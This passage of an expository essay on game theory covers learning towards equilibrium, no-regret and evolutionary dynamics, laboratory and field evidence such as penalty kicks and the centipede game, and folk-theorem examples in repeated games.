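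Loops of equilibria are rare because they depend on numerical coincidences in the payoffs. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that convergent rules exist for games without such coincidences. One rule is to choose an equilibrium and move straight towards it, but this requires computing the equilibrium first, which may be too hard. They conjecture that any rule that always converges must be impractical to follow at some step, unless there is a fast way to find equilibria. They proved this for two families of rules, but the general conjecture is open.

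These theorems show that players do not eventually reach equilibrium in every game, so anyone who assumes they will needs a reason that applies to the game in question. The theorems do not show that people usually fail to reach equilibrium.

### Learning to avoid regret

Avoiding regret in the long run is an easier goal for learners. A player's regret about an action is how much more the player would have earned by always taking it, given what the others did. Under a no-regret rule, the average regret per round about every action shrinks to zero or below, whatever the others do. When all players use such rules, the frequencies with which they play each combination of actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, a well-known result that Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues restate.

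To understand these, imagine a mediator who draws a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player which action to take. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying after hearing the advice. They form a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by ignoring the mediator and always taking the same action. If π gives the probability of each combination, the conditions for player i are

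correlated: Σ π(a, s₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(b, s₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0 for every pair of actions a and b, and

coarse: Σ π(s) [uᵢ(s) − uᵢ(b, s₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0 for every action b.

The first sum covers everything the others might do when the mediator recommends a, and the second covers all combinations.

In Shapley's game, suppose the mediator is equally likely to choose any of the six cells that don't pay zero. If Bruce hears "top", he knows Sheila is equally likely to choose centre or right. Top then pays him 1.5 on average, middle pays 1 and bottom pays 0.5, so he obeys. Sheila obeys for the same reason. They average 1.5 each, compared with 1 in the Nash equilibrium. Learners don't need a mediator, because responding to the same history can coordinate their choices.

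Uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria in every game. Players need only eliminate regrets of the form "whenever I chose top, I should have chosen middle". Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, not entirely seriously, a law that there must be "some coordination either in the equilibrium concept or in the dynamic".

Coarse correlated equilibrium is a much weaker standard. Suppose passing in the corridor is worth 1, being blocked is worth 0, and each person can also carry a heavy bag, which lowers the carrier's payoff by 0.1. Bruce and Sheila carry bags every day, but they always choose the same side as each other, left on half the days and right on the others. Each averages 0.9. Always keeping to one side without a bag would earn only 0.5, so neither wishes they had done that, although both would be better off every day without the bag. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of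 Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, construct no-regret rules that lead players to choose only actions like carrying the bag, which are worse than an alternative whatever the others do. They also show that players can eliminate regrets about substitutions as fast as possible while their behaviour remains chaotic.

### Learners who think ahead

The learners described so far ignore their influence on each other. Schipper (2015), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, asks why a player would stick to such a rule if the player could teach others. In the earlier example of two firms, every unit earns 12 minus total output, and in equilibrium each firm produces 4 and earns 16. If Sheila uses fictitious play, Bruce can produce 6 in every round. At first he earns only 12, but as she observes more rounds of 6, she cuts her output towards 3 and his earnings rise towards 18. Play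 converges to outputs of 6 and 3, which are not an equilibrium of the stage game because Bruce's best response to 3 is 4.5.

Schipper proved that if an uncoupled rule leads to equilibrium in every game, players will not always have reason to follow it when the others do. Some classes of games are exceptions, including those, like the stag hunt, in which one outcome is best for everyone. In these games, teaching can help both players. For example, if Bruce works hard from the fourth round on, regardless of his record, Sheila will join him in the seventh.

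A player who thinks this way needs beliefs about the other's plan for the whole repeated game. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that such players can learn to play an equilibrium too. In their model, players know their own payoffs, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose the best plan given those beliefs, taking future payoffs into account. Each player must also give some probability, however small, to the plan the other is actually following, a condition called a "grain of truth". The players will then eventually predict each other's behaviour almost perfectly and play almost as they would in some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

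The grain of truth can be small because evidence accumulates quickly. Suppose Sheila is 99 per cent sure that Bruce tosses a coin each week to decide whether to work hard, and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that he will work hard for as long as she does. Every week in which both work hard doubles the odds in favour of the second plan. After ten such weeks, she is 91 per cent sure of it. But the theorem does not determine which equilibrium they will reach, and endless slacking is one possibility.

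In 1997 John Nachbar gave a reason to doubt that rational players would have a grain of truth in their beliefs. Suppose Bruce and Sheila each assume that the other's plan depends only on what happened last week. To work out which of these plans Bruce is using, Sheila must remember more than a week, so her own plan will generally not be one that he considered possible, and the same is true of his plan and her beliefs. They could consider plans that depend on more weeks, but the best response may then require remembering even more. Nachbar proved more generally that in many games, if players consider a varied enough set of plans and can learn to predict all of them, their best responses lie outside that set.

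The grain-of-truth premise can still hold. It holds when two people already expect each other to follow a particular equilibrium, but the theorem was meant to explain such expectations. The premise is more plausible for coworkers, who have seen each other's likely plans before, than for strangers.

### Populations that copy success

In evolutionary models, people need not form beliefs at all. More successful behaviour simply becomes more common, because people copy it or, in biology, inherit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives the biologist John Maynard Smith's definition of a strategy that can survive this process. Write π(x | y) for the payoff of x against y. A strategy σ is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy μ, either

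π(σ | σ) > π(μ | σ), or π(σ | σ) = π(μ | σ) and π(σ | μ) > π(μ | μ).

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, when almost everyone uses it, a few newcomers who use any other strategy do worse and die out. Such a strategy is a best response to itself, so a population that uses it is in a Nash equilibrium. Not every Nash equilibrium is evolutionarily stable, however. For example, rock, paper, scissors has a Nash equilibrium but no evolutionarily stable strategy.

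In the two-person stag hunt, both levels of effort are evolutionarily stable. If p is the share of people who work hard and successful behaviour grows in proportion to how far it beats the average, then

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(5p − 3).

Hard work spreads if p, the share of people who work hard, starts above 0.6 and disappears if it starts below that, even if nobody knows the threshold. If every starting share were equally likely, the population would end up slacking in 60 per cent of cases.

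Mixed equilibria are less reliably stable. In the earlier market of bold and cautious traders, an even split is stable if all traders are alike. But Mailath shows that it is unstable if each deal takes place in one trader's shop and traders can behave differently as owners and as visitors. If slightly more than half the owners are bold, visitors do better by being cautious, which makes boldness even more profitable for owners. Eventually all owners are bold and all visitors cautious, or the other way round.

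People also go on making occasional mistakes and trying new things. Michihiro Kandori, Mailath and Rafael Rob modelled the long-run effect of this. In their model, workers move towards the better action given what the population did last time, and each then has a small chance of switching at random. Suppose 100 workers play the two-person stag hunt with random partners. About 40 of them must slack at once for the population to leave the high-effort equilibrium, while about 60 must work hard at once for it to leave the low-effort one. As random switches become rarer, the chance of 60 workers switching at once shrinks much faster than the chance of 40 doing so. In the long run, the population therefore spends almost all its time in the risk-dominant equilibrium, in which everyone slacks.

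Higher pay can reverse this result, but the pay required grows quickly with team size. If slacking pays 3 and everyone is equally likely to work hard or slack, hard work is the better choice in a team of two only if joint success pays more than 6. Joint success must pay more than 12 in a team of three, and more than 1,536 in a team of ten.

The result also depends on how people err. James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed in 1996 that if the error rate can vary with the state of the population, errors can select any equilibrium in which each player has only one best response. For example, workers who are unhappy when everyone slacks might experiment more often than workers in a successful team. That seems plausible, so the earlier result gives a reason to expect safe equilibria to last, but does not show that populations always settle on them.

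### Which games settle, and how fast

Experience leads most reliably to equilibrium in games that players could solve by repeatedly deleting actions that are not a best response to any belief. A player who follows fictitious play never chooses such an action. The other players' records of past play therefore fill up with the remaining actions, and they eventually stop choosing actions that are not a best response to any mix of these. The process repeats until only the equilibrium is left, without players having to think about each other's rationality.

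Fictitious play also settles in potential games, in which a single number rises whenever any player gains by changing only their own action. In the two-person stag hunt, this number can be 0 when the players choose different efforts, 2 when both work hard and 3 when both slack. Because each improvement raises the number, players who switch to better actions one at a time can never return to an earlier combination of actions. Choosing between congested roads is usually a potential game too, which supports the traffic example.

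In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, fictitious play leads the proportions in which players use their actions to settle on an equilibrium, although the players may keep switching actions. The same is true of almost all two-player games in which one player has just two actions. These include the games that Selten and Chmura's students played, yet the students' choices were still some way from equilibrium after 200 rounds. The doubt about these games is therefore whether people learn by fictitious play.

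*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) shows that when there are many players and each has few actions, a simple rule reaches a pure equilibrium (one in which no player randomizes) in almost all games that have one.

A guarantee of convergence is of little use if convergence takes longer than people have. In the population of 100 workers, the wait for 40 simultaneous slackers could exceed any human lifetime. Glenn Ellison showed that change can be much faster when people deal only with their neighbours. Suppose the workers stand in a circle and each plays the stag hunt with the two people next to them. A worker with one slacking neighbour does better by slacking, since high effort yields an average payoff of only 2.5. If two adjacent workers slack by mistake, they will go on slacking, and their neighbours will join them in the next round. Without further mistakes, the whole circle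 will be slacking 49 rounds after the first two mistakes.

Learners who count every past observation also slow down as they gain experience, because each new observation changes a long record very little. In the 1990s there were roughly 18 aircraft hijackings a year, most of which ended peacefully, and crews and passengers had learned to comply. Under the payoffs in Fudenberg and Levine's model, passengers should fight back only if more than half of hijackers intend to kill them. A passenger who learned by fictitious play and remembered 180 peaceful hijackings would have needed to see more than 180 suicide attacks before resisting. But on September 11, 2001, the passengers of United Airlines Flight 93 heard about the other attacks by telephone and fought back within half an hour of the hijacking.

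The passengers had realised that their hijackers were almost certainly part of the same plot, which they could not have learned by counting past hijackings. By contrast, the US Federal Reserve took four decades to give up the idea that slightly higher inflation would permanently reduce unemployment. Learning models that treat every observation alike cannot explain both cases.

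## What experience does in experiments and in the field

The economist Ken Binmore accepts that newcomers often play far from equilibrium, but he does not think anyone should judge game theory by them. *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) lists his three conditions for confidently predicting what people will do: the game is reasonably simple, the incentives are adequate, and players have enough opportunity to learn by trial and error. It adds that game theorists cannot ignore experiments that persistently refute their predictions when all three conditions hold.

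Binmore and Swierzbinski (2006), in *A Little Behavioralism Can Go a Long Way*, claim that in the vast majority of relevant experiments, people move towards a Nash equilibrium if they have enough time and enough money is at stake. Experimenters have tested each part of this claim, usually by having people play the same game many times with changing partners, so that nobody can reward or punish a particular person later.

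### Time to learn

With practice, people reach equilibrium in some markets. Fudenberg and Levine describe an experiment by Angela Sutan and Marc Willinger in which groups of five people acted as competing suppliers. The equilibrium price was 65, and prices settled near it fairly quickly. If the suppliers had always expected the last price to repeat, prices would have swung wildly. After a low price they would all have produced nothing, the price would have risen to 100, and they would then have produced far too much.

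Fudenberg and Levine calculate that suppliers who expected the average of the last two prices would have converged at about the observed speed. Using the last two prices instead of only the last one can determine whether prices converge at all. Suppose that for every unit suppliers' expected price is above 65, the actual price falls 1.2 below 65, and for every unit it is below 65, the actual price rises 1.2 above. If suppliers expect 70, the price is 59. If they then expect 59, the next price is 72.2, and the swings keep growing. But if the last two prices were both 70 and suppliers expect the average, the next prices are 59, 65.6, 68.2, 62.7 and 64.4, and the swings shrink.

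The rush-hour traffic example is less well supported. It rests on the experience of one of the two economists, who tried many routes over the years and concluded that equilibrium fits well, and on traffic engineers' usual assumption that it does. Still, commuting is a favourable case for equilibrium, because drivers face nearly the same choice every weekday, learn the result within hours, and have almost no influence on each other.

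Practice also moves people towards equilibrium in public goods games. Each member of a group can keep some money or put it into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally. The group earns most if everyone contributes, but each person earns most by contributing nothing. Binmore and Swierzbinski, drawing on a survey by John Ledyard, say that novices cooperate somewhat more than half the time, but that cooperation falls with experience until about 90 per cent contribute nothing. The other 10 per cent hardly seem to respond to experience.

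This decline may not be due to learning. Many people say they would contribute if others did, so they may stop because others disappoint them rather than because they have understood the game. Andreozzi (2022) reviews the evidence in *Ken Binmore*. When experimenters form new groups after contributions have collapsed, people start contributing again, as if they had forgotten what they learned. But Maxwell Burton-Chellew and his colleagues found that many people also matched the contributions of computers that chose at random, which suggests that these people were confused about the game. In a 2020 experiment, Andreozzi and his co-workers asked people in every round how much they would give in response to others' contributions. Most were willing to match others at first, but by the tenth round about 60 per cent would give nothing whatever the others gave. Learning therefore seems to explain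 a good part of the decline, but not why contributions recover in new groups.

### The same experience, seen differently

Drew Fudenberg and Alexander Peysakhovich found that people can fail to learn even when their opponent's strategy never changes. In their experiment, a computer drew a value v between 0 and 10 for an object, with every value equally likely. The object was worth v + 3 to the buyer. The buyer named a price, and the computer sold whenever v was below that price.

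A bid of b buys the object with probability b/10. The objects it buys have an average v of b/2, so the average profit is

(b/10)(b/2 + 3 − b) = 0.3b − 0.05b²,

which is largest when b is 3. Yet people's bids settled at an average of 5.18. Someone who always bid that much would earn 0.21 per round, less than half of the 0.45 that a bid of 3 earns.

The computer sells only the low-value objects, just as Sheila sold Bruce her used car only when it was a bad one. But neglecting this cannot be the whole explanation, because a buyer who neglected it completely would expect any purchase to be worth 8 on average and would bid 4.

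Fudenberg and Levine point to recency, the habit of giving recent observations more weight than older ones. Even after some 20 rounds, people seemed to rely mostly on the last two. Recency can raise bids. Suppose a buyer learns v after every round but remembers only the latest one. The best bid in that round would have been just above v, and bids chosen this way average about 5. In another version, where the object was worth v + 6 and the equilibrium bid was 6, the average bid settled slightly below 6. The apparent success of equilibrium in that version is probably partly luck, because recency pulls bids towards the middle of the range, which is near the equilibrium.

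The experimenters also gave people ten results at a time. People who saw the ten results separately still relied too much on recent ones, and their bids did not converge to equilibrium, while the bids of people who saw only the average did. A single purchase at a price of 5.18 can bring anything from a loss of 2.18 to a gain of 3, so one or two purchases are weak evidence of whether the bid is good. An average of ten is much stronger evidence, and it leaves no latest result for people to overweight.

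"Enough time" therefore depends on more than the number of rounds. Fudenberg and Levine suggest that the laboratory may also differ from some real decisions in the form in which people receive information. A central bank looks at last month's figures but mostly uses statistical models built on decades of data, while a shopper or a new employee is more likely to remember the last couple of occasions.

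### Lessons that are too cheap to learn

The ultimatum game, in which both players get nothing if the responder refuses the proposer's offer, is the best-known example of behavior that hardly changes with practice. Gale and colleagues argue that this is because proposers and responders face very different pressures to learn. Their explanation doesn't assume that people care about fairness.

Andreozzi illustrates the argument with 4 euros, of which the proposer can offer the responder either 2 or 1. Suppose 90 per cent of proposers offer 2, and 90 per cent of responders would reject an offer of 1. A proposer who offers 2 gets 2. One who offers 1 gets 3 a tenth of the time, or 0.30 on average, so the low offer costs 1.70 per round. A responder who starts accepting low offers gains 1 euro each time one is made, which is a tenth of the time, or 0.10 per round on average. Proposers therefore quickly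 learn to offer 2, which makes low offers rarer and gives responders even less reason to learn to accept them.

Gale and colleagues simulated large populations of players dividing 40 units. More successful strategies spread, and a few players made errors. When all strategies were equally common at the start and responders made errors at least as often as proposers, play usually settled on offers of 7 to 9. These are Nash equilibria, because enough responders would refuse a lower offer, but they are not subgame perfect. When responders made far fewer errors than proposers, offers fell to 1, the subgame perfect outcome. Gale and colleagues think responders are in practice more careless than proposers, because they lose less from a mistake.

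The simulations also show how long learning can take. In one that Binmore and Swierzbinski describe, proposers began by offering about 33 of the 40 units and eventually offered 10, but hardly anything changed for about 5,000 rounds. Experimenters commonly consider about ten rounds plenty of time for learning.

### More pay and more choices

If people miss equilibrium because they don't care enough about the money, higher pay should bring them closer. Mookherjee and Sopher tested this in *Learning and Decision Costs in Experimental Constant Sum Games* (1997) with master's students at the Delhi School of Economics. Each student played 40 rounds against the same opponent, with one winner per round. A win paid 5 rupees in some sessions and 10 in others. The stakes were high, since students earned about 150 rupees on average and a month's room and board in a student dormitory cost about 600.

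Some students played a game with four actions and others played one with six. The six-action game was the four-action game with one action split into three, so equilibrium predicted essentially the same behaviour in both.

Doubling the pay made little difference to how far students were from equilibrium. Row players in the four-action game would choose their third action 37.5 per cent of the time in equilibrium. They chose it 44 per cent of the time when a win paid 5 rupees and 42 per cent when it paid 10. Each player also had one action that was never better than one of their other actions and sometimes worse. Students chose this action more often when the pay was higher, but they mostly stopped choosing it as the game went on.

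The number of actions mattered more. Row players chose their first action less often than equilibrium predicts when they had four actions, and more often when they had six. Earlier experiments had found that people play close to equilibrium when each has only two actions and full information, as in matching pennies. These results support Binmore's insistence on simplicity, but they suggest that few situations are "reasonably simple" enough, since most jobs are more complex than a game with four actions and two possible results.

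Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009), in *Testing the TASP*, found that higher pay can move people away from equilibrium. They added a fourth action, Dumb, to rock-paper-scissors and made two versions of the game. Dumb pays 90 against any of the other three actions and nothing against itself. In both versions, the only Nash equilibrium is to choose Dumb half the time and each other action a sixth of the time.

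The two versions differ in the payoffs for winning and tying with rock, paper or scissors. A win pays 150 and a tie 60 in the stable version, compared with 120 and 90 in the unstable one. A loss pays nothing in either. According to the theory of fictitious play, players approach equilibrium in the stable version, but in the unstable version they abandon Dumb and end up cycling between rock, paper and scissors, as in Shapley's game. When most people are playing rock, for example, paper pays close to 120 and Dumb pays only 90.

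In the experiment, 144 participants in groups of twelve played about 80 rounds, each with a new random partner. In the high-pay sessions, each point was worth two and a half times as much.

| Version | Pay | Dumb: equilibrium | Dumb: observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | Low | 50% | 42% |
| **Stable** | High | 50% | 38% |
| **Unstable** | Low | 50% | 37% |
| **Unstable** | High | 50% | 26% |

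Quantal response equilibrium also fails here, because it predicts that people will make fewer errors and come closer to Nash equilibrium when the stakes are higher. Learning theory correctly predicts that higher pay will push people away from equilibrium in the unstable game. But it also predicts that the strategy Dumb will disappear from that game, and Dumb became more common over time in every version.

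People also did not seem to learn the way fictitious play describes. Cason and colleagues estimate that participants responded almost entirely to the payoffs they had received rather than to what other actions would have earned. Mookherjee and Sopher likewise found that the average past earnings from each action predicted the Delhi students' choices better than their opponents' past behaviour did.

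### Right on average but predictable

In Engle-Warnick and Hopkins (2006), *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, people played three-action games in fixed pairs. Their average behaviour was close to equilibrium, even in a game that is unstable in theory, but their choices followed strong cycles.

Matching the equilibrium proportions is only a partial success, because people can choose each action as often as equilibrium requires and still follow an obvious pattern, like Bruce and Sheila in the corridor. A mixed equilibrium also requires unpredictability, which people in laboratories often find harder to achieve than the right proportions. Cason and colleagues mention several experiments on competing sellers in which prices averaged about the equilibrium level but moved in persistent cycles.

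### Professionals on their own ground

Professional athletes satisfy Binmore's conditions better than almost any laboratory volunteer. A tennis player has practised serving for years, the stakes are high, and the main choice is simply whether to serve to the receiver's left or right. In equilibrium, a server must win equally often with serves to either side. If serves to the left won more often, the server should hit more of them until the receiver came to expect them.

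In 2001 Mark Walker and John Wooders examined ten matches between leading male tennis players. The servers' win rates in the two directions differed no more than chance would produce, but the players changed direction too often to be truly unpredictable. The sample was small. If a player serves 70 times in each direction and wins about 65 per cent of the points, the two win rates must differ by about 16 percentage points for a standard test to distinguish the difference from luck.

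Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and Wooders largely removed this doubt in 2023 with nearly half a million serves from more than 3,000 matches. Men's win rates were very close to the theory's predictions, and women's were somewhat less close. Higher-ranked players were closer to equilibrium than lower-ranked ones, as we would expect if skill and practice bring people towards equilibrium. But players who are better at being unpredictable will also tend to rise in the rankings.

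Penalty kicks in football allow a more direct test, because researchers can estimate the payoffs. The ball reaches the goal so quickly that the goalkeeper must choose a side at about the same moment as the kicker. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta collected 1,417 penalties for a 2003 study. Kickers have a natural side, which is their own left if they are right-footed. The table gives the percentage of penalties scored.

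| | Goalkeeper: kicker's natural side | Goalkeeper: other side |
|---|---|---|
| **Kicker: natural side** | 69.9 | 92.9 |
| **Kicker: other side** | 95.0 | 58.3 |

If goalkeepers choose the kicker's natural side 58 per cent of the time, kickers score just under 80 per cent of the time whichever side they choose. Goalkeepers do equally well on either side if kickers choose their natural side 61 per cent of the time. In practice, professional goalkeepers chose the natural side 58 per cent of the time and professional kickers chose it 60 per cent of the time. Palacios-Huerta also found that players' choices did not depend on their earlier ones.

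Penalty kicks are probably the best evidence that a mixed equilibrium can describe what people do. Footballers don't need to solve equations to play this way. If a kicker favours one side too much, goalkeepers will dive to that side more often, helped by the records coaches keep.

### Does the skill carry into the laboratory?

Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij next asked whether footballers' skill at being unpredictable carried over to other games. In 2008 they reported that Spanish professionals also played close to equilibrium in abstract laboratory games, including one with cards, while students did not.

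Wooders re-examined the card game data in 2010 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The professional footballers' overall proportions were closer to equilibrium than random play would normally produce. A fair coin tossed a hundred times usually lands heads between 40 and 60 times, so a roomful of people who all got almost exactly 50 would not have been tossing coins. The footballers seemed to balance their choices deliberately, so that a player who used a card too much in the first half of the experiment used it too little in the second, a pattern an opponent could in principle exploit. On these measures, the students were closer to equilibrium than the professionals.

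Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley also ran such games in the laboratory, with American professional footballers and with expert poker and bridge players. All three groups played far from equilibrium, and Cason and colleagues summarise the result as professionals doing no better than students. Overall, the evidence suggests that athletes learn to be unpredictable in their own sport, with its particular cues and opponents, but apply little of this skill in a card game.

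### Chess players and the centipede game

In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop or pass. Passing increases the total payoff but risks letting the other player take the bigger share.

| Who stops | Bruce gets | Sheila gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Bruce, on turn 1** | 4 | 1 |
| **Sheila, on turn 2** | 2 | 8 |
| **Bruce, on turn 3** | 16 | 4 |
| **Sheila, on turn 4** | 8 | 32 |
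| **Bruce, on turn 5** | 64 | 16 |
| **Sheila, on turn 6** | 32 | 128 |
| **Nobody** | 256 | 64 |

On turn 6, Sheila gets 128 by stopping and 64 by passing, so she should stop. Bruce knows this, so he should stop on turn 5 and get 64 instead of 32. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, so Bruce should stop on turn 1. He does so in every Nash equilibrium, not only the subgame perfect one, because if play would end later, one of the players could gain by stopping a turn earlier.

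Students almost never stop on the first turn in the centipede game. Chess players are used to reasoning backwards from later moves, so two research teams asked them to play. In 2009, Palacios-Huerta and Volij reported that 69 per cent of the chess players in their field experiment stopped on the first turn, including every grandmaster who moved first. But in 2011, Levitt, List and Sadoff found that chess players almost never stopped on the first turn.

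*Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices* (Rampal, 2016) compares the two studies. In the centipede game, Palacios-Huerta and Volij's chess players stopped on the first turn more often when they faced another chess player than when they faced a student. Palacios-Huerta and Volij concluded that play depends on whether capable players know that their opponents are capable too. Levitt and his colleagues also had their players race to 100, a game in which two people take turns adding a number to a running total and one of them can always force a win. Many chess players solved it, but those who reasoned backwards best in this game still rarely stopped on the first turn of the centipede game, so they cannot have passed because they were unable to reason backwards.

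Passing is often sensible. If Bruce passes once and plans to stop on turn 3, he gets 16 if Sheila passes and 2 if she stops. This is better than taking 4 now if he thinks the chance that she will pass is more than one in seven. A player who has met ordinary people should usually be that confident. The studies disagree about what chess players do with each other, perhaps because players in different studies expected different things of one another.

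### Practised players among newcomers

Most real groups contain both practised people and newcomers. Rampal studied such mixtures with a two-player game in which neither player can gain by cooperating. The players take turns removing one, two or three items from a box of nine, and whoever takes the last item loses. The second player can always win by bringing the total removed in each round to four, which leaves the opponent with the last item.

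Before the game, each player says whether they want to go first or second, and the computer follows one of the two requests at random. Winning pays 500 units to the player who went first and 200 to the player who went second, and losing pays 50. A player who asks to go first gives up a certain win for a larger prize that they get only if the opponent makes a mistake. If the chance of a mistake is m, going first pays 500m + 50(1 − m) on average, which is more than 200 when m is above one-third.

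Rampal gave 74 people twelve rounds of practice with each other, and they learned the safe strategy. He then mixed them with 80 people who had never seen the game, and told everyone whether their opponent was experienced. Practised players asked to go first significantly more often when they faced a newcomer. Newcomers made no such distinction. In another version, he did not tell practised players who was experienced but let them watch their opponents play against a computer. They asked to go first more often after seeing an opponent lose.

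In the subgame perfect equilibrium, both players choose to go second. The experienced players had learned to do this, then stopped for good reason. A player who departs from a game's equilibrium has not necessarily failed to learn the game.

Robert Slonim similarly found that only experienced players took their opponents' experience into account in guessing games like Nagel's. Guesses stopped moving towards equilibrium whenever new players joined. An organisation with high staff turnover may therefore never reach equilibrium, even if everyone who stays for a year understands the situation perfectly.

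### Do the conditions protect the theory from refutation?

An experiment tests assumptions about its own design as well as the assumptions about preferences and knowledge that concerned Weibull. The design assumptions listed in Smith's *Method in Experiment* (2002) include adequate payoffs, suitable participants and clear instructions. When a prediction fails, experimenters tend to look for a fault in the design before they reject the theory. Andreozzi recalls that in the 1950s Nash was unimpressed by experiments that contradicted game theory, and asks whether the theory becomes unfalsifiable if its defenders can always say that people did not understand the game.

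Binmore's conditions can be treated as predictions and tested. If people depart from equilibrium because the pay is low, higher pay should bring them closer to it. Higher pay had little effect in Delhi, and it moved play further from equilibrium in the unstable version of rock, paper, scissors. The condition that players have enough time is harder to test, because a defender of the theory can respond to any negative laboratory result by asking for more rounds, even 5,000 rounds of the ultimatum game. The theory might prove right after that many rounds, but few people will ever play any game that often with the rules and payoffs unchanged.

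Binmore does accept evidence against his views. He and his co-workers concluded from the ultimatum game that theorists should not rely on subgame perfection to predict behaviour. The 2025 experiments by Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten cast similar doubt on trembling-hand perfection. But any division of the money can be a Nash equilibrium outcome in the ultimatum game, so these results hardly test Nash equilibrium itself.

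Selten and Chmura's twelve games are a much better test because they meet the conditions about as well as any laboratory experiment is likely to. Yet the students were still some way from equilibrium after 200 rounds. By the standard that Gale and colleagues set, theorists cannot ignore this result.

The conditions are therefore best seen as a rough and incomplete description of where equilibrium works. They leave out whether learning leads towards the equilibrium, whether people receive feedback they can interpret, and whether the people they meet are practised too. Penalty takers have all three advantages, while buyers who see one noisy result at a time do not, however many rounds they play. A theorist using the conditions to make a forecast should say beforehand how many rounds and how much pay will be enough, since otherwise a failed prediction can always be blamed on too few rounds or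 too little pay.

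## Repeated dealings with the same people

In most of the experiments in the last section, people had a new partner in every round. Colleagues, neighbours and married couples deal with the same person again and again. All this practice ought to help them reach an equilibrium, but their encounters are parts of one long game rather than separate short games.

A long game offers far more plans. Each round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so a complete plan for just three rounds covers 21 situations (one at the start, four after the first round and sixteen after the second). There are more than two million such plans. People see what their partner does but not the plan behind it. If Sheila and Bruce cooperate every week, Bruce can't tell whether she would punish a lapse or forgive it. Even when Gill and Rosokha had students pick their plans from a list, they did not tell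 the students which plan the opponent had picked.

There is also a difficulty for the theorist. A long relationship has so many equilibria that almost any behaviour may fit one of them.

### The folk theorem

The folk theorem shows that an endlessly repeated game can have many Nash equilibria. Any list of average payoffs per round, one for each player, has an equilibrium that produces it if the list meets two conditions and the players care enough about the future.

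The payoffs must be feasible, meaning that some mix of the stage game's outcomes yields them. They must also be individually rational, meaning that no player gets less than they could guarantee themselves if everyone else tried to hold them down. In symbols, player i's average payoff vᵢ must satisfy

vᵢ ≥ min max uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ),

where the others choose s₋ᵢ to make i's best available payoff as low as possible. If players discount the future at all, each must get slightly more than this.

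In such an equilibrium, everyone follows the intended pattern as long as the others do. If someone departs from it, the rest hold that person down to the guaranteed level. Departing brings a gain in one round but losses in later ones, and a patient player cares more about the losses. Fudenberg and Levine add that, under some technical conditions, the same payoffs are possible in a subgame perfect equilibrium, where punishing is also in the punishers' own interest.

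Fudenberg and Levine use a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs (Bruce's first).

| | Sheila cooperates | Sheila defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Bruce cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bruce defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each can guarantee 1 by always defecting. The theorem therefore allows an equilibrium in which both cooperate forever and average 2. It also allows one in which Sheila always cooperates while Bruce defects two weeks in every five, giving him an average of 2.4 and her 1.2. She may resent this, but if he would respond to any protest by defecting forever, she does better to accept it, provided she is patient. Fudenberg and Levine, who helped prove modern versions of the theorem, accept that game theory does not make precise predictions about repeated games.

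### A hundred dials

In 2023 the researcher and blogger Jessica Taylor published an extreme example of the theorem. A hundred prisoners each have a dial that runs from 30 to 100. The temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of all the dials, and everyone wants it as low as possible. Turning any dial down helps everyone, so in a single round the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 30. But if the prisoners play forever, everyone choosing 99 can also be an equilibrium.

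A temperature of 99 is feasible, since everyone can choose 99. The worst the others can do to one prisoner is choose 100. If that prisoner chooses 30, the temperature is (99 × 100 + 30)/100 = 99.3. No prisoner acting alone can guarantee anything better than 99.3, so 99 also meets the second condition.

Suppose the prisoners follow a rule that everyone chooses 99. If anyone chooses less than the rule requires, everyone must choose 100 in the next round and then return to 99. Choosing less than 100 in a punishment round triggers another one. A prisoner who chooses 30 instead of 99 lowers the average by 0.69 degrees for one round but makes the next round 1 degree hotter, so obeying is at least as good if δ is 0.69 or more. In a punishment round, choosing 30 instead of 100 lowers the average by 0.7 degrees and again makes the next round 1 degree hotter, so obeying is at least as good if δ is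 0.7 or more. These are the only two situations the rule creates, so if δ is at least 0.7, nobody gains by departing from the rule, whatever has happened before, and the equilibrium is subgame perfect.

A follow-up post, *Explaining "Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems"*, uses a simpler rule in which everyone punishes a departure by choosing 100 forever. This is also a Nash equilibrium if δ is at least about 0.7, but one reader pointed out that it is not subgame perfect. Once everyone is at 100 forever, no further punishment is possible, so each prisoner would do better to turn the dial down. The one-round punishment is credible because prisoners who don't carry it out would lose the return to 99 that follows it.

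Two prisoners can defeat either rule by both choosing 30 whatever happens. The worst the other 98 can do is choose 100, which makes the temperature (98 × 100 + 2 × 30)/100 = 98.6, so both are better off than at 99. Nash equilibrium does not rule out gains from such joint changes. Halpern calls an equilibrium k-resilient if no group of up to k people can gain by changing together, and this one is not 2-resilient.

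Less extreme versions are much harder to escape. Suppose the norm is 80 and the punishment is still one round at 100. A prisoner who disobeys gains at most 0.7 degrees and then loses 20, so even people who hardly care about the next round will obey. Each person who holds out lowers the punishment temperature by only 0.7 degrees, so it takes 29 holdouts to bring it below 80.

### Would people ever get there?

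The example annoyed many readers. Some objected that it has no predictive value, because there is an equilibrium at every temperature from 30 to just below 99.3. The follow-up post largely concedes this. It describes Nash equilibrium as a piece of mathematics that predicts behaviour in some games but not others, and leaves the question of which equilibria arise to behavioural economics and sociology.

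Others asked how the prisoners came to expect this. A prisoner could hardly have learned from experience that the others would answer a 30 with 100, since nobody has a reason to follow the rule until almost everyone else does. If the prisoners had announced their plans beforehand, it is hard to see why they would all have announced this one.

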